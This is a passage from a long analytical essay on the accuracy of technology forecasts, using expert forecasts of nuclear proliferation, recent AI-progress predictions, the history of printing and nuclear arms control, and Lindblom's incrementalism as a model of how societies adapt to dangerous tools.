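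The experts averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, and the others averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also scored a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change happened during the period. The rule had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share in advance.

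| Topic | Years ahead | Same probability for every case | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts' error was half as large as the rule's, even at 25 years. On borders, both groups were clearly more accurate than the rule at first, but most of that advantage was gone by 25 years.

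*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers' reply to three commentators, gives the forecasts for individual countries, which show the experts' advantage more clearly. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons in the period and declared themselves nuclear powers. On average, the experts had given each of them a 71 to 75 per cent chance of doing so within 25 years, while the other forecasters had given them 51 to 54 per cent. For Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which did not build the bomb, the experts' figures were about half the other forecasters' or lower. One of the 1997 forecasters had said that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

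Both groups overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, by about two percentage points over 5 years and six points over 25, though not over 10. Specialists overestimated less than the others, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected they would exaggerate the danger most because it makes their work look important. When specialists gave a country a more than 50 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Both groups expected slightly too little change in borders.

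The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helped with nuclear proliferation but not with border changes because the causes of proliferation are more regular. A country needs fissile material, engineers, money and a strong motive, and other governments have a few standard ways of stopping it, so a specialist can check the same factors for each suspected country. Borders change through civil wars, referendums, invasions and the collapse of empires, and an expert on Quebec may know nothing about Eritrea. Treisman's explanation fits the results, although he offered it after seeing them.

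### How much the result can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study, which nobody had planned as a serious test of long-range forecasting. It included four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They assessed about one country a minute, on a scale that made them choose either 0 or 10 per cent for unlikely events, and 65 per cent of all the answers were 0. The researchers deliberately picked questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, about things that rarely change. Above all, only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success at identifying them rests on three cases in a single run of history.

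Iran could easily have built a nuclear bomb too. The experts had put the chance of that happening within 25 years at 52 per cent. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built one, the experts' lead grew slightly. When they rescored them as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also done so, everyone's scores became much worse, and the experts' lead shrank but did not disappear.

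Nuclear war is a more worrying case. In 1997 the experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the others put it at 18 per cent. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used, they would have scored worse, and a reader choosing whom to trust would have drawn the opposite conclusion from a single event. The Brier score also penalises people too little for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 10 per cent, and it happens, they score 0.98 and 0.81, which are both terrible and not very different. The researchers recommend the logarithmic score for such questions, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two people would then score 4.6 and 2.3, so the first does twice as badly.

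Forecasters also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over long periods. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, regardless of what happened before, the chance of at least one in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20 per cent risk over five years therefore becomes 67 per cent over 25. Most people in the study whose initial estimates were 10 per cent or more raised them by less than the formula requires, though the nuclear experts came closest to it. A government that gets only a five-year forecast and extrapolates from it mentally is likely to underestimate the risk over a generation.

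Averaging many people's forecasts is an easy way to improve accuracy. The average was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, presumably because individual errors were largest there and partly cancelled out.

The researchers also fitted curves to their results and extended them to 50 and 100 years. On these curves, the nuclear experts would still do better than someone who always says 50 per cent, but nobody forecasting borders would do so after about half a century. These results are only weakly encouraging, because each curve rests on three points and always saying 50 per cent is a poor way to forecast rare events. At 25 years, predicting that no country would change its nuclear status scored 0.12, less than half the error of always saying 50 per cent.

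### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Most old forecasts of technology were too optimistic, but some recent forecasts about AI were too cautious, which is evidence against discounting every bold forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, about risks to humanity and several technologies. After reviewing the questions whose deadlines had passed, it reported in 2025 that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. Across this question and three others about standard tests of AI, the superforecasters had given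 the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the typical expert on its newer panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts looked about three years ahead, and the questions are so closely related that four misses are little more evidence than one. But they concern capability, which is supposed to be the easy part to predict, and forecasters could have extended a measurable trend. Superforecasters usually start from the base rate and move away from it cautiously. That works well for questions like whether a border will change, but poorly for a technology that is improving several times faster than it used to.

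### Predictions of social effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is one of the few studies to directly compare predictions of technical changes with predictions of their consequences. Fewer than half of the American forecasts Wise collected had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of consequences were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes themselves. General technical expertise improved accuracy only a little, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

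The original post in *Futurism's Track Record* similarly suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at judging social consequences or which products people would want. Its author calls these impressions, formed from reading many old predictions, and wishes someone would do a proper survey.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compares what people expected of the telephone, from its invention in 1876 to the Second World War, with what happened. According to Elon University's summary of the forecasts he gathered, people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, change politics and war, take business from the post office and let people leave the cities. Some journalists and reformers also thought it would defeat crime. Many people were mistaken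 even about what the telephone was for. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes how, a century earlier, it had seemed obviously suited to one-way broadcasting.

Alexander Graham Bell did much better in an 1878 letter to investors. He described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that would connect any two of them, and eventually a network joining distant cities. He understood the device and had thought about what customers would pay for. His readers also had the money to build the network, and a forecast is easier to get right when its readers can carry it out.

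Several of the social predictions are still hard to judge. Pool pointed out that the telephone helped people and firms spread into the suburbs, but also helped firms concentrate their offices in skyscrapers, where messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts. Predictions that it would empty the city centres and predictions that it would do the reverse were therefore both half right. Its effect on democracy is also hard to judge, because during its first century many countries with telephones became more democratic and several became dictatorships.

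Social scientists with modern data did no better on average than simple statistical models in a forecasting tournament that Igor Grossmann and colleagues published in 2023. The 86 teams received past figures on matters such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and then forecast each of the next twelve months. The simple models included one that repeats the historical average and one that extends a straight line. The teams also did no better than the pooled guesses of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject and if they used simple models themselves. The tournament began in the spring of 2020, and the pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict. In other ways, the task was easier than forecasting the long-run effects of a technology, because the teams had to look only one year ahead, at quantities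 already being measured, and did not have to work out how any technology would affect them.

On this evidence, people have been best at forecasting what technologies will be able to do, at least in fields with a steady trend. They have often predicted dates too early or too late. Their forecasts of how technologies would be used have a mixed record. Kahn and Wiener were right about computers in business, and Tetlock's specialists were good at predicting which governments would acquire nuclear weapons, but early observers misjudged how people would use the telephone.

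Forecasts of technology's long-run effects on institutions have hardly been tested. Wise and Pool had only loosely worded predictions without probabilities to work with. Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities on questions about borders over a 25-year horizon, and borders are institutions of a sort, but nobody asked how a technology would affect borders. For a proper test, researchers might ask people today for the probability that most democracies will hold national elections online by 2050. The outcome would show whether elections had changed, but to learn whether the forecasters understood the technology's effect, researchers would also have to work out what elections would have been like without it.

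## What was expected of printing and of nuclear weapons, and what happened?

People recorded their hopes and fears about printing and nuclear weapons early on, although they rarely gave probabilities. Historians also know a good deal about what followed, so the two cases give some idea of which long-run effects people foresee and which they miss. Printing has had more than five and a half centuries to change institutions, and nuclear weapons have had just over eighty years.

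### What people expected of printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of a German monastery, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* to persuade monks to keep copying books by hand. He argued that writing on parchment could last a thousand years, while a printed book, made of paper, might last two hundred, and that copying kept monks from idleness. Two years later he had the work printed. He was wrong about paper, since many books from the 1400s are still in good condition. More importantly, he did not anticipate that within about forty years many German monasteries would close, partly because of ideas spread in print.

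Popes and kings saw a political danger in printing, but they thought of it as a problem of bad books. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to punish people who printed, sold or read heretical works. In 1515 Leo X issued a decree that began by praising the invention, but forbade anyone in Christendom to print a book without the Church's approval. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up printed posters attacking the Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing in his kingdom, but he gave up the ban within weeks.

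The early orders did little to slow the trade. According to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, governments, guilds and the Church put up few barriers before 1500 to anyone with the skill and money to open a press. The Church was also one of the printers' best customers. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) notes that it ordered liturgical books, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. The institution that lost most from printing therefore helped pay for its spread, which it probably would not have done if its leaders had foreseen how much it would lose in the next century.

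In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world". He thought that no empire or religious sect had had a greater influence on human affairs. But he was writing 170 years after Gutenberg, when the effects were already clear.

### What the press did to cities and churches

Books quickly became cheaper and more plentiful. Dittmar reports that their price fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Estimates of the number of volumes printed in that time range from nearly 8 million (Rubin) to about 20 million (Fourie, *What is an Incunabulum?*). Fourie puts the next century's output at almost 200 million.

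Economists who looked for an effect of printing on countries' productivity or income per head found none. Dittmar looked at cities instead, because printers worked in cities and sold mostly to people who lived there. He identified 205 European cities that had a press by 1500 and compared their growth with that of cities similar in size, location and political institutions. From 1400 to 1500 the two groups grew at about the same rate. Over the next century the cities with an early press grew faster and ended up about 21 per cent larger than comparable cities without one.

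Printers might have chosen cities that were already about to prosper. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects a city's growth only through whether it got a press. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and the metal alloy for the type was a trade secret, so presses reached cities near Mainz first. Using distance in this way gives a much larger estimate of printing's effect, about 78 per cent. Depending on which estimate is right, printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of all city growth in the sixteenth century.

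The uncertainty is wider than that range, because the standard error of the larger estimate is half the size of the estimate. The data are compatible with anything from an effect of about 1 per cent to a tripling in size. The benefit was concentrated in ports, where merchants could use printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping. In cities without a port, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

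Rubin used the same method to study the Reformation, the movement that split Western Christianity after Martin Luther attacked the Church's practices in 1517. Luther called the press "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and his thirty publications sold over 300,000 copies in about three years. Using distance from Mainz, Rubin estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The abstract of the published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives only the 1600 figure, as a minimum.

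Simpler comparisons, which adjust for a city's known characteristics but do not use distance from Mainz, give much smaller estimates. They show no clear effect in 1530, and differences of about 9 points in 1560 and 11 in 1600. Rubin argues that cities where the Church was strong bought a lot of printing but were slow to become Protestant, so simple comparisons understate the effect of the press. This is plausible, but it means that most of the estimated effect depends on the assumption that being near Mainz mattered only because of printing.

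If being close to Mainz made cities Protestant, and Protestants taught more people to read, some of the growth that Dittmar attributes to printing may have come from religion. Dittmar's results hold when he adjusts for Protestantism, but Rubin, using a smaller sample, found no relation between a city's distance from Mainz and its growth in the sixteenth century. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) again links the press to Protestantism, though with a similar method. There is fairly good evidence that printing helped the Reformation, but only poor evidence of how much.

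The reformers did not foresee the effects of their own movement either. They wanted religion to matter more in people's lives, but the Reformation produced "rapid economic secularization" in Germany, according to a study by Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman quoted in the Acton Institute's *Did the Reformation lead to ‘economic secularization’?*.

### Was it the press, or the people who used it?

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that the press itself caused the change. Scribes added new mistakes with each copy, so a text got worse as it spread. A printer could make a thousand nearly identical copies and correct errors in the next edition. Scholars in different countries could therefore discuss the same diagram on the same page by letter and build on a fixed record. One of her examples is the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius,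 who kept improving his 1570 atlas with corrections from readers.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were unreliable. Printers pirated each other's work, changed texts and left out lines. In 1610, for example, a Frankfurt printer reissued Galileo's report on the moons of Jupiter without permission and replaced the careful pictures of the moon's surface with crude woodcuts, so buyers of that edition got a fixed but inaccurate record. On Johns's account, people made print trustworthy over two centuries through printers' guilds that registered titles, booksellers with reputations to lose and learned societies that supervised their own publications.

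Johns is convincing about reliability, but many of the effects of printing did not depend on reliable books. A pamphlet against the pope worked just as well with spelling mistakes, because it mainly needed to be cheap and arrive quickly. Johns also observes that people went on copying by hand long after Gutenberg. Rubin answers that the speed of printing is what connects it to the Reformation. Rubin's results and Dittmar's support Eisenstein insofar as they show that having a press made a difference to a city, but they cannot show that it did so by giving texts a fixed form.

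Printing also had different effects in different places. Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, under a state that controlled most publishing, and nothing like the Reformation followed (though a writing system with thousands of characters also made type less useful). Within central Europe, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, on Naked Capitalism (2015), compares more than 190 towns and finds that those with more competing printing firms produced more Protestant material, even after adjusting for how much they had printed before. Town authorities could pressure a single printer more easily than several competing ones. So a forecaster in 1450 would have needed to understand the press and also to predict how many printers each town would have and who would control them.

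### How Europe adjusted to printing, and who paid

Rulers first responded to printing by trying to control it. In 1557 the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a near-monopoly of printing in return for help in policing it. Later decrees confined almost all presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and limited the number of master printers. These measures were capability control. The papal Index of Forbidden Books, first issued in 1559, tried to stop people from reading particular books without restricting the presses. By the definition used here, the Index was an adaptation, at least for those who agreed with the pope about what the harm was.

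Neither kind of control fully worked, because a banned author could usually find a printer across the nearest border. Parliament let the English licensing law lapse in 1695, partly because it hampered the trade and did not work well. The Index lasted until 1966.

Other adaptations dealt with problems the popes had not considered. Piracy discouraged people from paying for new books, and in 1710 the British Parliament passed the first modern copyright law, which gave authors and the publishers who bought their rights fourteen years of protection, renewable once if the author was still alive. Newspapers helped with rumour. The first known printed weekly appeared in Strasbourg in 1605. Publishers of weeklies had to sell to the same readers every week, so they had more reason to be accurate than pamphleteers, who could lie and disappear. In 1665 scholars in Paris and London founded journals that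 dated each discovery and let others dispute it in the next issue. Newspapers and journals did not stop false reports, but they gave readers some way to judge them.

Printing contributed to the break-up of the Western Church about seventy years after its invention, and Britain's copyright law came 260 years after it. Many of the people harmed died long before there were institutions to reduce the harm. The Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, according to a figure Rubin cites. In the 1570s Leiden, later a famous centre of publishing, lost a third of its people when Spanish troops besieged it. The Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which was partly about religion, killed somewhere between 15 and 35 per cent of the population of the German lands. Dynastic rivalry and taxes also caused these wars, but Dittmar argues that the wars cannot be treated as unrelated to printing,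 since print helped to create the religious divisions.

The gains went largely to merchants and the urban middle class, and occasionally to poorer people. One of Dittmar's examples is Thomas Platter, who wandered across Europe without money, started school at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books, and eventually became a schoolmaster and printer.

### What people expected of nuclear weapons

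The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the danger of the atomic bomb obvious, and many people soon expected nuclear weapons to spread widely and to be used again.

The British novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow made an unusually definite prediction about nuclear weapons in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He argued that plutonium is relatively easy to make, so a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. If enough states had enough bombs, he said, some would explode through "accident, or folly, or madness". He called it certain that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and that some of the bombs would be going off within ten.

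The first two steps concern what states could do, and Snow assumed that they would do it. The third is reasonable over a long enough period, but it does not give a deadline. Using the formula for accumulating risk from the previous section, a 1 per cent chance of an explosion each year adds up to about 10 per cent over ten years. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion in a decade, the annual risk would have to be about 26 per cent, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high.

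President John F. Kennedy was more careful, making his forecast conditional and hedging it. On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful" in agreeing a ban, the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. People who quote the forecast often give less weight to the condition. For example, Gard (2012), in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis.

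George Orwell had done better in October 1945, in a newspaper essay called *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that cheap weapons help the weak and expensive ones help strong states. The bomb was so expensive that only two or three giant states were likely to have it, and they would probably agree not to use it on each other. This would end large wars but bring "a peace that is no peace". Orwell reasoned from the cost of the weapon and the behaviour of powerful states, and he got the outline of the next forty years roughly right, which is partly why we remember the essay. He was wrong to fear that such states would be almost impossible to overthrow from within, since the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991.

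### Why so few countries built the bomb

By 1970 five countries had tested nuclear weapons and Israel had secretly built some, which makes six where Kennedy had feared ten. India tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine nuclear-armed states, which SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built six bombs and then dismantled them. So the spread that Kennedy thought possible in seven years has still not happened after sixty-three. (The forecasters whom Tetlock and colleagues scored also overestimated proliferation, but by much less.)

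The official explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested by 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, and about 185 others have promised not to acquire any and to admit inspectors. The treaty probably helps by reassuring countries that their neighbours are not building bombs. But a country that has already decided against the bomb loses little by signing, so the large membership is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea had misreported its plutonium, but they could not prevent it from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

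Alliances explain why some of the countries that worried people most did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection instead. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and stopped under American pressure. The United States also twice made Taiwan close down its programme. These governments depended on American protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. But Britain and France had the same protection and still built their own weapons, and Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s without belonging to an alliance.

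Sweden's decision is easier to explain by low demand for the bomb. A bomb is expensive, frightens the neighbours, and makes its owner a target. Only about thirty countries have ever seriously looked into building one, and about ten built one. Argentina and Brazil had both worked on technology that could have led to weapons. Their interest in a bomb had already faded when they agreed to inspect each other in 1991, after civilian governments had replaced the generals.

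Snow underestimated how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, but that difficulty cannot be the main reason so few countries have one. Getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium is much harder than designing the bomb. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to design one, and in under three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged workable. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market but never made it work. But Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being poor, and most of the rich countries that could have succeeded did not try.

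Low demand and alliances therefore seem to explain more of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome than technical difficulty does. The treaty's effect is harder to separate out, because it works partly by lowering demand. If the treaty kept one country from building a bomb, a neighbour that would have wanted its own in response may never have had to consider building one.

### Why nobody has used one in war since 1945

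Slow proliferation does not explain why the countries that had nuclear weapons did not use them. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that a government does not attack because it expects a devastating reply. This fits how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved towards each other, but it does not explain why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam, or why the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons on opponents who had none.

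The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. In support of her view, American officials complained in private during the 1950s that public horror was limiting their options. But the taboo may be weaker than it looks. In a survey that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013, Americans read about an imaginary strike on a terrorist laboratory. When told that a nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one, about half preferred the nuclear attack. Leaders may also have held back because their allies would have objected, or because there were few suitable targets.

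Two incidents make luck hard to dismiss as an explanation. In the first, on 24 January 1961, about a month after Snow's speech, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened as it would have over a target, and the bomb went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the laboratory responsible for the mechanisms that control those steps, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe for the United States.

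The second incident took place on 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm before he could be sure it was one. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

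It is debatable how close either incident came to disaster. The switch at Goldsboro was meant to prevent an accidental explosion, and it did. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Still, these were the kinds of accident and folly that Snow had in mind, and he was less wrong than a count of explosions suggests. A later section discusses how much can be concluded from a run of years without nuclear war.

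### The nuclear institutions, and where they stand in late 2026

Governments built institutions for nuclear weapons much faster than they had for printing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections, was founded in 1957. After the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war in 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. More than 90 governments had signed the test-ban treaty by September 1963, as Kennedy noted at another *President's News Conference* (1963). From 1972, the two countries negotiated a series of limits on their long-range weapons. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

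Several of these institutions have since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), although inspections had stopped with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further. Russia offered to keep to the limits if the United States did the same. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the first six months without the treaty. China has a much smaller arsenal and is reluctant to join.

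The Kremlin said in late September that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Later that week the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. Such a declaration does not limit weapons or provide for inspections.

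The number of warheads available for military use has started to rise again, by roughly 130 in a year. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer publish its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy has changed drastically since 2022 in Finland and Sweden, which used to support disarmament from outside any alliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 190 members, and the test ban of 1963 remain in force. But low demand for nuclear weapons and American protection were much of the reason the number of nuclear states stayed low, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't guarantee that either will continue.

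Nuclear weapons have so far done the most harm to the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where between about 110,000 and 210,000 people had died by the end of 1945. Testing harmed others who had no say in it. Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo explosion made people ill on Rongelap, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the islanders had to leave their homes. People living near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and miners who dug uranium on Navajo land also suffered harm to their health. A nuclear war would harm far more people, so the full harm from these weapons is not yet known.

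### Did the warnings help to prove themselves wrong?

Kennedy made his forecast to win support for a test ban. In a speech that June, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he argued that a ban would help the nuclear powers deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". He got a partial ban within months. After China tested a bomb in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee for advice, and it urged him to make stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a much higher priority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The fear of a world with 25 nuclear powers led to policies to prevent it, much as Crookes meant his warning about wheat to lead chemists to nitrogen.

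It is less clear that the policies made the difference. The test ban can have done little, because it allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it. More than half of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. The arms race also accelerated, as Snow had expected it to without an agreement, but the explosions he forecast did not happen. His forecast therefore looks wrong, even allowing generously for the condition he attached to it. Some countries would not have built nuclear weapons even without the warnings. The warnings probably contributed to the inspections and to some of the American pressure on allies, but not to Sweden's lack of enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

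There was no comparable warning about printing. Its effects depended on millions of readers, who used cheap books for purposes that neither Gutenberg nor the pope had chosen. A nuclear bomb has one main effect, which anyone could see in photographs, and a handful of governments decided whether to build one. This made the danger easier to foresee and act on, but the outcome was still hard to predict, because people who understood the weapon well misjudged how many governments would want it.

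| | Printing | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What people expected | Less durable books, idle monks and more heresy | Many nuclear states within 10 to 15 years, and probably nuclear explosions in war or by accident |
| What happened | Cheap books, faster growth in some cities and help for the Reformation | Nine nuclear states, no use in war since 1945 and several near-misses |
| How institutions changed | Licensing and censorship, then copyright, newspapers and learned journals | Inspections, test bans, alliances with nuclear guarantees and arms limits, some of which have lapsed |
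| How long it took | About 70 years to the Reformation and 260 to modern copyright | 12 years to an inspection agency and 25 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Who bore the cost | Religious minorities and civilians in the wars of religion | The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, uranium miners and people near test sites |
| What people foresaw | The danger of heretical books, but hardly any of the wider social effects | The danger, but not the slow spread or the long period without use |

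## How do societies adapt to a dangerous tool?

Publishers, scholars and parliaments each adapted to printing by dealing with a problem of their own, and nobody planned the overall result. Charles Lindblom thought most sensible policy comes about in roughly this way. He described the method in a 1959 article, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", and argued that it usually works better than trying to settle everything in advance.

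### Lindblom's method

Lindblom contrasted muddling through, or the branch method, with what he called the root method. An official using the root method ranks all the values at stake, lists every policy that might serve them, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for any complicated problem, because officials lack the information and the time, and people disagree about the values. Officials using the branch method start from existing policy. Another difference, according to *Muddling Through*, the University of Utah's teaching notes on Lindblom's article, is that officials using the root method settle their objectives before comparing policies, while those using the branch method settle the two together.

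Suppose an official has to deal with coal smoke in a city. She considers only a few changes, such as banning the dirtiest coal in the centre or requiring taller chimneys, and compares each with the present rules. She only has to decide whether slightly cleaner air is worth slightly more expensive heating, not what clean air is worth in general. She then picks a change that enough people will support, whatever their reasons. Doctors may want less bronchitis, while the gas company may want more customers. After a winter, she looks at the smoke and the complaints and adjusts the rule.

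She will have missed something. Taller chimneys, for example, may drop their soot on the next town. Lindblom relied on other people to catch such mistakes. He thought every important interest has a watchdog, and in this case the next town's council will certainly complain. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment and, in a passage quoted in *Assessing incrementalism*, claimed that it often secures "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think of everything.

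This partly answers the difficulty in von Neumann's call for small, correct decisions. Lindblom's approach requires only that someone notice a wrong decision fairly soon and still be able to change it.

Critics objected that small steps cannot reach distant goals. Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that this method works only where existing policy is satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. A powerful new technology may change both. Amitai Etzioni added in 1967 that a series of small steps may lead back to where it started.

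Lindblom replied in 1979, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", that a quick succession of small steps can change more than an occasional large one, because small steps provoke less opposition. Cutting a harm by 3 per cent a year halves it in 23 years, while waiting for a large reform that never gets through parliament does not reduce it at all. But he also conceded that interests have unequal influence, and that business in particular has far more than its rivals. Lead in petrol is an example of this imbalance, because the children who breathed it had no watchdog for decades.

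His reply works for goals that people can approach gradually, but not for changes that are useless or dangerous until they are complete. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, everyone had to switch on the same morning.

Researchers have accepted Lindblom's criticism of the root method more readily than his alternative, the branch method. According to *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing*, the evidence for the criticism has grown stronger since 1959. The branch method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, although many applied fields use its main rules of thumb.

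### Where people can reduce the harm

Lindblom described how to choose between changes but gave little guidance on where to look for them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that was meant for artificial intelligence but fits any dangerous tool. It divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures aimed at the first two stages are called capability control, while adaptation addresses the last three through avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

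Drunk driving is a simple example. Breath tests and late buses are avoidance, because they make a drunk person less likely to drive. Seat belts and crash barriers are defence, because they make a crash less likely to injure anyone seriously. Ambulances and compulsory insurance are remedies, because they limit the damage after an injury. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the American road safety agency in 1966, sorted safety measures in much the same way, by whether they work before, during or after a crash.

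Some measures are hard to classify. A driving licence limits who may use a car, so it is closer to capability control. An airbag changes the car itself but leaves it as fast and useful as before, and Bernardi and colleagues count it as an adaptation.

They also describe a cycle of three steps that a society has to repeat. People identify and assess a risk, then look for possible responses and compare them, and then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. What they learn from the measurements feeds into the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. (Others use the word more broadly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a definition of it as the ability of communities to cope with outside stresses.)

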